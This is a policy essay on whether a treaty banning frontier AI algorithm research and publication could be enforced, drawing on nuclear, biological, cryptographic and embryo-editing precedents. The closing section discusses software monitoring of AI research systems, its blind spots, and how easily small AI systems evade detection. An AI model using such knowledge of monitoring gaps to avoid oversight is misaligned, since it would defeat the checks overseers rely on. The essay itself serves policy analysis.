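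This voluntary ban covered only a few experiments and left people free to publish. As far as anyone knows, scientists in the West complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the safety precautions matched the danger. The pause therefore lasted only about seven months for most experiments, but longer for the riskiest ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, turned the advice into rules for its grantees. *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* describes this as the moment when biologists lost their freedom from government control, as physicists had with the bomb. The NIH gradually relaxed the rules when the feared accidents did not happen.

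The pause was easy to keep because it was narrow, the field's leaders had proposed it, and everyone expected it to end. It did not bind governments with other aims. The Soviet Union had just begun building Biopreparat, a secret organisation that employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons, and its scientists used genetic engineering for years after Asilomar.

A dispute in 2011 concerned whether to publish in full research on the H5N1 bird flu virus, which kills many of the people it infects but rarely passes between them. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the mutations and methods that would let someone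 repeat the work. The board had no power to compel them, but both journals held the papers back while the authorities looked for a way to give the details to scientists who needed them.

No one found a workable way to limit who received the details. Health officials in countries with bird flu wanted the mutations so that they could look for them in local viruses, and it was hard to decide who else should get a copy or how to stop the copies from spreading. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The next month the American board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers and new information about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

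The Dutch government went beyond advice and told Fouchier that sending his paper to an American journal was an export of dual-use technology and required a licence. He objected and at first threatened to publish without one, but he applied in April and got the licence within days. In 2013 a Dutch court upheld the requirement, ruling that the work did not qualify for the exemption for basic research. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientific paper needs an export licence.

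*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about five and six months after the board had advised against it. Flu researchers had also agreed in January to stop such experiments for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to a year. Experts could not keep the details restricted for more than about six months, even though they agreed on the danger and were dealing with only two papers and two cooperative journals.

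### How AI compares

Keeping a result secret is most useful when publishing it would save readers years of work. The carbon measurement was such a result, since without it the Germans pursued the wrong approach and never recovered. But Weart stresses that no single discovery showed how to build a bomb, and the Americans still needed years and enormous factories after making the main discoveries. By contrast, anyone who understood the RSA report could write a working program within days.

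A few AI discoveries, such as the transformer, save a great deal of work. Most improvements are much smaller, and a company that misses one can often find another. A publication ban would therefore help most if superintelligence depended on a few large discoveries that nobody had made yet and officials recognised them in time.

Dangerous AI papers would be difficult to recognise before publication. The Berkeley physicists did not notice that they had published a step toward plutonium. The NSA reviewed and approved the grant that Ron Rivest later used to develop RSA, and according to the agency's internal history, the proposal was too general for anyone to spot the threat. The flu papers were easy to recognise because the researchers had set out to make a dangerous virus more contagious, but a new AI method may look like an ordinary improvement in machine translation.

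A government would have more trouble finding reviewers who could tell which AI papers mattered than hiring enough people to read them. The best judges of a new AI method work for the companies that the law would restrain. Wallerstein thought that voluntary review might not work outside cryptography partly because the NSA used codes itself and understood the research, which is rarely true of a government agency. The NSA reviewed fewer than 100 papers a year, while researchers submitted more than 20,000 to one AI conference, NeurIPS, in 2025. But 90 people who each read one paper every working day could get through 20,000 in a year, and a government that feared extinction could surely afford to hire them.

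The proponents' best answer is that AI, unlike cryptography, requires scarce equipment. Anyone with the PGP code could use it on a home computer, but a physicist with a perfect bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium. Scher and colleagues argue that advanced chips can limit AI development in the same way, because they are expensive and specialised and developers need thousands of them to build a frontier model. A leaked paper would then be of little use to someone without the chips. The ban would not have to be perfect, because inspectors could catch some of the people who broke it.

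This makes AI considerably more like nuclear weapons than like cryptography, but there are two important differences. Better designs can reduce the minimum amount of material a bomb needs, but they can't cut it threefold every year, as better algorithms may do with the number of chips AI needs. Chips are also already in datacenters all over the world, whereas nobody had any plutonium in 1940. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the longer an agreement takes, the further chips may spread and the more the bottlenecks in making them may ease.

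Proponents could reply that this is exactly why they want to restrict algorithms as well as chips, and nuclear history has a good example. The first uranium enrichment plants were hard to hide because they were huge and used so much electricity. Gas centrifuges do the same job in a much smaller building with a small fraction of the power. West Germany and the Netherlands began classifying their centrifuge research in 1960, at American urging, because the method could help other countries build bombs in secret.

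Secret centrifuge designs leaked in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took them home to Pakistan. He still had to buy special metals and parts from companies in several countries and spend years getting the machines to work, which gave foreign governments time to notice. An AI engineer who took an algorithm to a group that already had enough chips could start training a model with it the same day.

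## Whom a criminal law would deter

Proponents have offered two estimates of how well a ban would work. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess, without giving data, that a law against publishing clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". Scher expects the total effort put into frontier AI research, published or not, to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

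The two guesses about how much would continue differ by a factor of 10 to 100. If 99.9 percent of people stop, 0.1 percent carry on, while Scher expects 1 to 10 percent of the effort to remain. Part of the gap may arise because one guess is about people and the other is about effort, and a few researchers with government backing could account for a lot of effort. Scher's range is more cautious. It is also more relevant to preventing superintelligence, because someone who obeys a publication ban may still be improving algorithms in private.

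### How many people would be left

How many people make up 0.1 percent depends on the group. Scher and colleagues counted a total of 2,708 contributors named in the announcements or technical reports of six leading models. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, such as Anthropic and xAI, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that between a few million and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. On these estimates, 0.1 percent is 5 of the technical staff, 70 of the conference attendees and, if 10 million people have basic knowledge, 10,000 of them.

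The company researchers matter most for building superintelligence, and the core of that group is even smaller. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Five defiant researchers scattered across several companies would make little progress. The 10,000 are less worrying than they sound, because the evidence for the size of that group includes the number of people who have taken a popular online course in machine learning, and very few of those people could improve on a leading company's methods.

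The 70 conference attendees are a bigger worry for a publication ban than the five company researchers, because the attendees write papers and a single paper can reach everyone. If illegal papers equaled 0.1 percent of NeurIPS submissions in 2025, there would be about 20 a year. Most would probably be of little use to anyone, but a single paper introduced the transformer.

The 99.9 percent is also a guess about people in general, and AI researchers are not typical, since many of them think their work is the most important in the world. If 3 percent of the 5,000 carried on, there would be 150 of them, which is Luan's upper limit. Scher's range would leave between 50 and 500. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, and Moonshot AI listed 168 authors for its Kimi K2 model. So 500 people would be enough for a frontier company, if they could find each other and get the chips, but 50 probably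 would not.

### What a tenth of the effort could achieve

Suppose that better algorithms would otherwise keep cutting the necessary compute threefold each year, the rate MIRI uses. If progress is proportional to effort, a tenth of the effort produces half a year's normal progress in five years, which improves the methods by a factor of 3^0.5, or about 1.7. But researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's experiments or wait for the same result, so progress may be closer to proportional to the square root of effort. The square root of a tenth is about 0.32, so five years would bring nearly 1.6 years of normal progress, which is a factor of about 5.7.

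| Effort that remains | Five-year gain if progress is proportional to effort | Five-year gain if it follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 243 | 243 |
| 10 percent | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 percent | 1.06 | 1.7 |

The gains in the lower rows are tiny compared with 243, and a treaty could allow for any of them by setting its limit on training somewhat lower at the start. The choice of model matters more over 20 years. With a tenth of the effort, the gain would be 9 in the proportional case but about 1,000 in the square-root case. In the square-root case, sixteen H100s could finish a training run that now takes 10²⁴ operations in less than two days.

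Yudkowsky remarks in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. This supports the square-root assumption, under which a ban would slow progress less. A ban could be more effective than this suggests, because people who work illegally cannot easily share results, so ten small groups would achieve less than one group of the same total size. The threefold rate also comes from years in which the field was gaining people and chips very quickly, and a field of constant size might have progressed more slowly. However, if the starting rate is tenfold a year, the guess in Epoch AI's survey, a tenth of the effort would bring a 38-fold gain in five years under the square-root assumption.

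### Why researchers might obey

The most obvious reason to obey a criminal law is fear of punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's later review, *Deterrence*, is more precise. The strong evidence is for the deterrent effect of the chance that the police catch an offender, while the prospect of a long sentence seems to matter much less.

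Some of the studies he relies on use sudden changes in the likely sentence. In Florida, offenders face adult courts and much harsher penalties from age 18, but researchers found almost no drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. It reduced their arrests by about 20 percent, though the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, a randomised trial found that even a short jail term was a powerful threat to people with unpaid fines when they were nearly certain to serve it.

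A legislature could therefore threaten AI researchers with 20 years in prison and achieve little if the researchers did not expect to be caught. A 1 percent chance of 20 years and a 10 percent chance of two years both average about ten weeks in prison, but Nagin's evidence suggests that the second would deter more people. Scher and colleagues say that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that states explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. On Nagin's evidence, a government would do better to spend its effort on catching people.

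Researchers publish partly to get credit, so they put their names on their papers. This would help a ban on publication, because the police could easily identify the authors. Someone could post a method anonymously, but an anonymous paper would not help them get a job or a grant. The people who would still post are mainly those who want the world to have the algorithm whatever happens to them.

Secret research is harder to deter. Nagin recounts that when German forces arrested the entire Danish police in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud changed less. This is probably because robbery happens where a patrol might see it. AI research is more like fraud, since it happens indoors on a computer.

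Most of the studies Nagin reviews are about street crime, though, and AI researchers have more to lose than most street criminals. He points out that people who are arrested can lose their friends' respect, their job and their social standing, and that these losses may be far worse than the official penalty. A researcher with a large salary and a work visa could lose both before a trial began. So a ban would probably deter most employed researchers even if the penalties were modest.

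Companies are easier to deter in some ways. They have offices, bank accounts, auditors and lawyers, and they can't easily hide a research department's work from its hundreds of employees. Scher describes established AI developers as generally law-abiding. But large companies sometimes break the law for years when it is profitable. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated in emissions tests before American regulators exposed it in 2015. An AI company could also describe forbidden work as something the law allows, such as making an existing product cheaper to run, which would be easier under a vaguer law.

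A ban may stop more research by driving away funding than by threatening researchers with prison. Frontier research needs billions of dollars, and Scher expects investors to withdraw when the work becomes legally risky. Even if nobody went to prison for breaking it, the ban could stop most of the work, because few people can afford to do it unpaid.

But unemployed experts may look for other customers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its nuclear scientists would sell their skills, and from 1994 the International Science and Technology Center helped keep them employed on peaceful projects. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers. Even at $1 million a year each, paying all 5,000 company researchers to do something else would cost $5 billion a year, which several governments could afford. Many researchers would not need the money,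 since the treaty lets companies keep running their existing models and they could stay employed doing that.

Finally, researchers care what other researchers think. Scher expects a ban to make the work shameful as well as illegal. Yudkowsky writes that AI researchers tell themselves that quitting would achieve little because others would take their place, and he agrees. A universal law might take away this common excuse by stopping the others too.

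But stigma works only if colleagues share the disapproval. The cryptographers who defied American officials in the 1970s had the support of most of their field. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That minority is worryingly large, but most respondents put the chance lower. Unless opinion changed a lot before the ban, many researchers might regard a colleague who broke it as unlucky or even brave.

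### Gene-edited babies and human cloning

Two recent cases in biology test whether the threat of prison can hold back a technology. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was later born to another couple. Chinese law on editing embryos was ill-defined, according to The Straits Times' *Why we must revisit the thorny issue of designing perfect babies*, but after an outcry a court used a broad statute against "illegal medical practice" to imprison him for three years.

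Nobody seems to have announced another such birth since. This is encouraging for proponents of an AI ban, but the laws mostly forbid using the technology, not studying it. Japan passed a law in July 2026 that will punish people who place edited embryos in a womb, which was already forbidden there but carried no penalty. According to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*, scientists may continue basic research on such editing under government supervision. In the United States, federal law stops the Food and Drug Administration from accepting applications to try embryo editing on patients, but Jewish World Review reports that there is no outright ban on privately funded laboratory editing. The closest equivalent in AI would be a law that forbade building superintelligence but left everyone free to look for better algorithms.

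Embryo editing has also drawn some investors and scientists. Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised $30 million, including money from Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Fortune (2025). That would buy about 1,000 H100 chips, roughly 60 times as many as the MIRI treaty would leave unmonitored. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, attracted a prominent fertility doctor and two biologists from a major primate research centre, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*.

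Manhattan Genomics and a third company, Bootstrap Bio, soon closed. They blamed money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. The law may have contributed by making investors cautious, but it did not deter Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics. She started another embryo-editing company, according to the Center's *Q&A*. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) reports that Preventive and another company, Origin Genomics, were still pursuing the idea in May 2026.

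Human reproductive cloning has an even cleaner record. After Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries outlawed the cloning of people, and Britain's 2001 law set a maximum sentence of ten years. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned girl, but never offered proof. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical obstacles may be smaller now, yet no human clone has been confirmed.

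The bans on human cloning and embryo editing probably make a ban on AI research look easier than it would be. Few people want a clone, and parents who fear passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead of edited. Both procedures are also dangerous for the child, so most doctors would refuse to perform them even if they were legal. But better AI algorithms save money for every company that trains a model. Anyone who breaks the laws on cloning or editing also needs a clinic, a willing mother and nine months, and other scientists can test the child's genes afterward. An AI researcher may need only a few chips, and a successful experiment may leave nothing for an outsider to see.

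### Who would carry on

People who believe in the technology are among the hardest to deter. Yudkowsky and Soares mention some in the AI industry who openly say humanity should give way to AIs, and who might continue regardless of the law. Probably many more think advanced AI will cure diseases and that people will die if it is delayed. They may feel a duty to break the law, and the respect of like-minded friends could make up for everyone else's disapproval.

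He Jiankui's case shows that prison may change such a person's behaviour even if it does little to change their mind. According to Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, which relays a New York Times report, he does not apologise for the experiment and says that people were not ready for it, but he also says that he now edits only the genes of mice.

Some apparent believers might stop if everyone else did. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he is in the race because it would happen even without him. A universal ban would test whether he and others like him meant it. Those who continued despite the ban would mostly be academics and small groups, and Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach that needs little compute.

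A criminal law would do much less to deter researchers whom a government protects. Scher lists a state running a secret project in hidden datacentres among the likely violators. Its researchers would have no reason to fear the local police, and they would have salaries, chips and colleagues, so none of the usual deterrents would apply. Such a project could also be small by government standards. It might employ 500 people, the high end of Scher's range for how many would continue the research, while the other 4,500 company researchers obeyed the law.

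A state may also punish a scientist and later find a use for him. China took away He Jiankui's passport, but he lives in a government-backed research hub near Beijing, in a flat provided by a sponsor he will not name. He says a state-funded medical academy has offered him a post. Benjamin Hurlbut, an American academic who has known him for years, thinks China now sees him as a potential asset. An AI researcher with valuable secrets might expect similar treatment, especially if relations between the great powers were worsening.

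Other researchers could leave the country. A Wall Street Journal reporter told KQED, a California public broadcaster, that Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Bootstrap Bio had planned trials in Honduras. The Japanese law has raised a similar concern that patients may go abroad for procedures they cannot get at home.

AI researchers could move more easily than fertility doctors, because they have no patients to bring and can do much of their work on a laptop connected to distant chips. Many countries would also welcome them. In 1992, the United States set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union, including experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A government outside an AI treaty could make a similar offer, and it would not need to attract many people, since DeepSeek listed 199 authors for its V3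 model.

The MIRI treaty deals with this danger mainly by controlling chips. Its members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that had not joined. Researchers who emigrated could still rent chips in member countries over the internet, but inspectors would monitor how those chips were used. A country outside the treaty could therefore take in 199 researchers much more easily than it could supply them with chips, unless it had bought chips before the treaty began.

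## Finding and stopping those who carry on

Even if a ban deterred nearly everyone, someone would still have to find the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to stopping people who enrich uranium in a garage, though enrichment takes special equipment and leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can collect with a cloth. AI research leaves few physical traces apart from its chips and the buildings that house them, and Scher points out that the research needs relatively few chips.

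Scher considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, an established AI company, and academics or other small groups with little money. Inspectors would know where to find the company and would only have to work out what it was doing, but they might not know that the secret project or the small group existed.

### What Articles IX and X require

Article IX of the MIRI treaty requires each country to have a national agency enforce the research ban. The agency would keep in touch with researchers who work near restricted topics and tell them where the limits are. It would impose penalties proportionate to the offence but heavy enough to deter, and the country would have to change its laws if they did not allow this. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries, so that a scientist who stumbled on a much cheaper way to train AI could hand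 it over instead of choosing between hiding it and publishing it.

Countries that distrust each other would not take each other's word that the agencies were doing their job. Article IX therefore suggests that American and Chinese officials interview people who work or have worked in or near restricted fields, and track where they are employed. The two countries could also station auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The treaty lists these only as possible measures, so a government could not tell from the text how much access it was agreeing to.

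Article X is mainly about gathering information. Each country would monitor the others with its own satellites and intelligence services, and promise not to interfere with the others' monitoring. Each country would also have to protect whistleblowers from dismissal, prosecution and violence, and offer asylum to them and their families. Confidentiality agreements would not bind anyone who reported a violation.

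The treaty's Executive Council could order a challenge inspection if there were credible information about a suspicious site. The country where the site is located would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. Both that country and the country that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

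However, the council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, gives countries no right to refuse one, though Scher notes that no country has yet used this kind of inspection. A veto would look suspicious and might provoke the other country to act on its own intelligence. But the veto power would still let the two countries most able to run a large secret project keep inspectors out.

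### An established company

Under the treaty, a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek could keep running its existing models for customers, but its engineers could not look for better ways to train new ones. The company would have to declare itself to inspectors and accept monitoring.

One option is to station inspectors inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But an inspector at an AI company would struggle to keep up with the changes hundreds of engineers make to its software. Scher suggests having an AI system check the code and experiment logs and report only possible violations to the inspectors, so the company could keep its other secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the system had been shown everything and could be trusted, which is hard to prove. Scher still thinks automated checks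 would be the best way to monitor declared organisations.

High-risk companies might also have to register their research plans and submit their results for review before publication. Registration would mostly prevent accidental violations, and a company caught doing unregistered research could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. Review before publication would resemble the system that American physicists set up in 1940, except that the law would require it. Computer scientists would have to change their habits, because they often develop their ideas in public code repositories long before there is a paper to review.

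A much cheaper measure is to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that the company is doing no restricted research. American law has similarly required chief executives to personally certify their companies' financial reports since 2002. Scher concedes that such statements would not work against a highly competent violator.

The company's products might reveal that it was using new algorithms. If a model became more capable than its known methods and training could explain, inspectors would have a reason to investigate, though not proof, because nobody can predict exactly how capable a model will be. Inspectors would be unlikely to notice an idea that an engineer worked out on paper, but the company would gain little from the idea before using it to train a model.

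The treaty includes a check at that point. Before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the company would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after confirming that it used only techniques on an approved list. They would only need to notice a method that was not on the list, without finding out who had done forbidden research or when. Scher considers this kind of check especially valuable, although it cannot detect training on chips that inspectors do not know about.

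### A small group with a few chips

A group of academics might do all its experiments on such chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI and helped write its treaty, estimated how much computing power this kind of research takes. He listed 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the paper that introduced each one, he added up the operations used to train every model and recorded the capacity of the hardware.

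This is the source of the earlier estimate that eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would also have ruled out only about half. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations, in most cases because they were more efficient ways to do the same arithmetic. Several of these still needed large clusters for brief tests. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. A single H100 could repeat them all in little more than a day at the speed assumed earlier.

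Barnett's appendix gives the hardware for 23 of the innovations, which allows a comparison with the treaty's monitoring limit of 16 H100s:

| Capacity of the cluster | Innovations developed with no more than this |
|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 6 of 23 |
| 8 H100s | 13 of 23 |
| 16 H100s | 15 of 23 |
| 100 H100s | 20 of 23 |
| 500 H100s | 23 of 23 |

The other 13 innovations, which include most of those that used the most operations, have no hardware figure. If all 13 needed more than eight H100s, the share possible on eight would fall from about half to 36 percent, which is still a lot for a cluster that costs about $250,000.

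Scher and colleagues say governments might have to lower the limit to eight H100s. This would have brought only two more of the 23 projects on Barnett's list under monitoring, and it would have given inspectors many more clusters to find. They think datacentres with 100,000 chips would be easy to locate, and probably those with 10,000 too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Scher calls a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all. The biggest cluster on Barnett's list was equivalent to about 485 H100s, so a search for chips might have missed all 23 projects.

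These figures probably understate how much computing power the research used. Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, and they may have run many others that failed. He also left out the earlier work that each innovation built on, the later stages of training, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. But most of these researchers had plenty of computing power and little reason to save it. If they had only a few chips, they would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

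The computing power used to develop a typical innovation is also rising. In Barnett's data, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware capacity about 2.1-fold. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would come from a cluster of about 1,000 H100s, which would be easier to find. It is unclear whether researchers need the extra computing power or are simply using the chips they have.

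Barnett's study supports the case for restricting research, since it suggests that limits on computing power alone would not slow algorithmic progress much. The same finding is also the strongest evidence that such a restriction would be hard to enforce. If important discoveries need only a few chips, inspectors who monitor large clusters will miss the people making them.

Police would have to look for the people instead. A colleague might report them, or an undercover officer might pose as a recruit or as someone with chips to rent. With a search warrant, police could look for notes, since research is difficult and people tend to write down what they have tried. These methods would catch some groups, especially careless ones, but three friends who trust each other and tell nobody might never be noticed.

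### Whether a small discovery is enough

Researchers with a promising result on a few chips do not yet know whether it will help a large model. Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, whom Scher cites, report that many ideas do well in small experiments but fail at larger scale. People who wanted to learn which ideas work at that scale would need more chips, and using more chips would make these people easier to find.

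Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest gains depend on scale is also evidence for this. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked for improvements that work at any scale. In experiments with small language models, these improvements together had the same effect as up to 3.5 times as much compute. That is only slightly more than a year of progress at MIRI's rate of threefold per year.

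The transformer is one of the innovations that depend on scale, but its inventors found it with less computing power than one modern chip provides. They could not have known how well it would work in a model thousands of times larger, but they published it, and companies with more chips found out. A small group working under a ban could invent a similar algorithm in secret, but it would need someone with more chips to test it at scale.

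Suppose a group invents a method that cuts a training run from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s would still take about five years to finish it, and if the group used a large declared cluster instead, inspectors would see that its method was not on the approved list. But if the method cut the run to 10²², sixteen H100s could finish in 18 days, and the treaty would not require anyone to report it. Checking monitored training therefore works well against small improvements but poorly against a thousandfold reduction, whether that comes from one discovery or from many small ones over the years.

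Until then, the main danger from a small group is probably that its ideas will reach a government with many hidden chips.

### A secret government project

A state can give its researchers money, chips, guarded buildings and protection from the police. Scher considers secret datacentres the hardest challenge, because people could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that help with the research.

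A project with tens of thousands of chips would be hard to hide from foreign intelligence agencies, which could notice its electricity use, construction or purchases. They might also notice if well-known AI researchers stopped publishing, changed jobs and no longer answered emails. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would most likely detect a large effort, but they acknowledge a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

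No army is likely to let foreign officials examine its computers freely, so the treaty would allow inspectors to use less intrusive methods at datacentres that are sensitive for national security. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but inspectors would know least about some of the places where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

Whistleblowers may be the best hope of finding a secret project, because somebody inside it may also fear superintelligence. Suppose each person involved has a 1 percent chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. A project with 500 people would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting through the year without a report, while a project with ten people would have about a 90 percent chance. A government would try to pick loyal people and watch them closely, but even if that cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent a year, the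 500-person project would have only about an 8 percent chance of staying secret for five years.

In practice, secrets can last longer than this, because people in a secret programme influence each other and may all fear the same punishment. Biopreparat, the large Soviet biological weapons organisation, had existed for about 15 years when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Western governments learned its true scale only after he defected. This is good evidence for offering asylum, but 15 years would be far too long to wait to discover secret work on superintelligence.

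Scher suggests paying informants as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI programme would need a different source of money, because a secret laboratory does not pay fines and a group of academics may be unable to. The treaty itself does not promise payments. Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see such payments as bribes to get citizens to betray their countries.

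Interviews are less promising because Article IX would let a researcher's own government oversee them to prevent mistreatment, and few people would describe a secret state project in front of an official of that state. Scher also lists polygraphs, though he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal might help investigators decide where to look next.

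Scher does not claim that his 28 measures together would be enough. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban on research. Whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work could start immediately, but the technology for checking what chips are doing still needs a lot of development. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he had already acknowledged that compliance would be difficult to verify.

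### Papers are easier to find than experiments

A publication ban would be much easier to enforce than a research ban, because readers have to be able to find a paper to use it, and the police can read the same websites. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses published scientific literature to look for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks governments could easily do the same with AI. They could also watch for public events and for people who announce that they are defying the ban on principle.

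Catching the author does not undo the harm. If someone posts a powerful new algorithm in the morning and the police arrest them that afternoon, thousands of people may already have copies. A government could prevent this only by reviewing papers before they appear or by deterring the author from posting. The arrest would still discourage others, and the authorities would learn about the new method at the same time as everyone else.

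Secret research gives the authorities no such warning. If a group runs an experiment on sixteen chips in a rented office and never publishes or sells anything, they may have nothing to find. The same is true of a company or government that uses its discoveries only to train its own models, which a publication ban would allow. A publication ban would therefore stop less than a ban on research, though it would be easier to enforce.

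A ban on publishing could make a research ban slightly harder to enforce. Someone who does banned research might publish it for recognition, and so reveal it. If publishing is a crime too, that person has another reason to keep quiet. Governments would also learn less about how efficient training had become, which they would need to know to set their limits on computing power. The treaty partly makes up for this loss by letting its technical body test models from monitored training runs to see whether a given number of operations is producing better models than before.

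A publication ban would still hinder a secret project, which could otherwise learn a great deal from thousands of academics publishing freely. Without their papers, the project would have to make more of its own discoveries. That would take more people and experiments, which would give investigators more to find.

### Countries outside the agreement

Police can act only within their own country or with another government's help, so none of these measures would work in a state that refused to join. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some nations might be reckless enough to build superintelligence even if most understood the danger (*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, in their book's online supplement). Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to persuade nearly every other country to join, and rely first on refusing to sell chips to any that don't.

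The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, a useful comparison, has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built bombs, and North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. Four exceptions in more than 50 years is a fairly good record for a nuclear treaty, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, one exception would be enough to kill everyone.

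To prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal, the MIRI treaty would require any country leaving to give 12 months' notice. During that time, the country would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It is hard to see why a country leaving to build superintelligence would agree to this. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, but the treaty doesn't include this.

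Article XII describes what members could do about a country that persisted. They would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these failed, or there were no time for them, a member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips, or attack its datacentres. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to explain it publicly and stop once the danger was over. The article forbids using such an attack to annex territory or change a government.

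There are precedents for using force against another country's facilities. Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli cyberweapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that being explicit about force would make its use less likely, since a government that expected to lose its datacentres would have less reason to build them.

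But the plan could also start a war. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a country outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise and might have nuclear weapons. The text does not require the Executive Council to approve an attack beforehand, so one member could attack based on its own reading of the evidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Evidence about a secret AI project could easily be worse, because a datacentre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a permitted model.

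Force is also much better suited to enforcing limits on chips than to enforcing a ban on research. An air strike can destroy a large datacentre, but not an algorithm that researchers have already copied or remember. If the work happens on a few machines in a university, there may be no sensible target. Even a government willing to bomb a datacentre with 100,000 chips would probably not bomb a computer science department, so the threat would not be very credible.

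### When AI systems do the research

Most of these methods depend on catching people, and AI systems may soon replace many of them. If a project that needed 500 researchers could manage with ten and many AI systems, far fewer people might talk, and foreign agencies would see fewer experts disappear from public life. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

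On the other hand, governments can monitor an AI system in ways that would be unacceptable for a person. Software could check everything people ask the system and everything it writes, and alert inspectors if it seemed to be working on forbidden research. Many AI companies already check their models' conversations for other dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. But a company would find it much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that it was checking everything. Running a finished model also takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if nearly all the relevant clusters were monitored.

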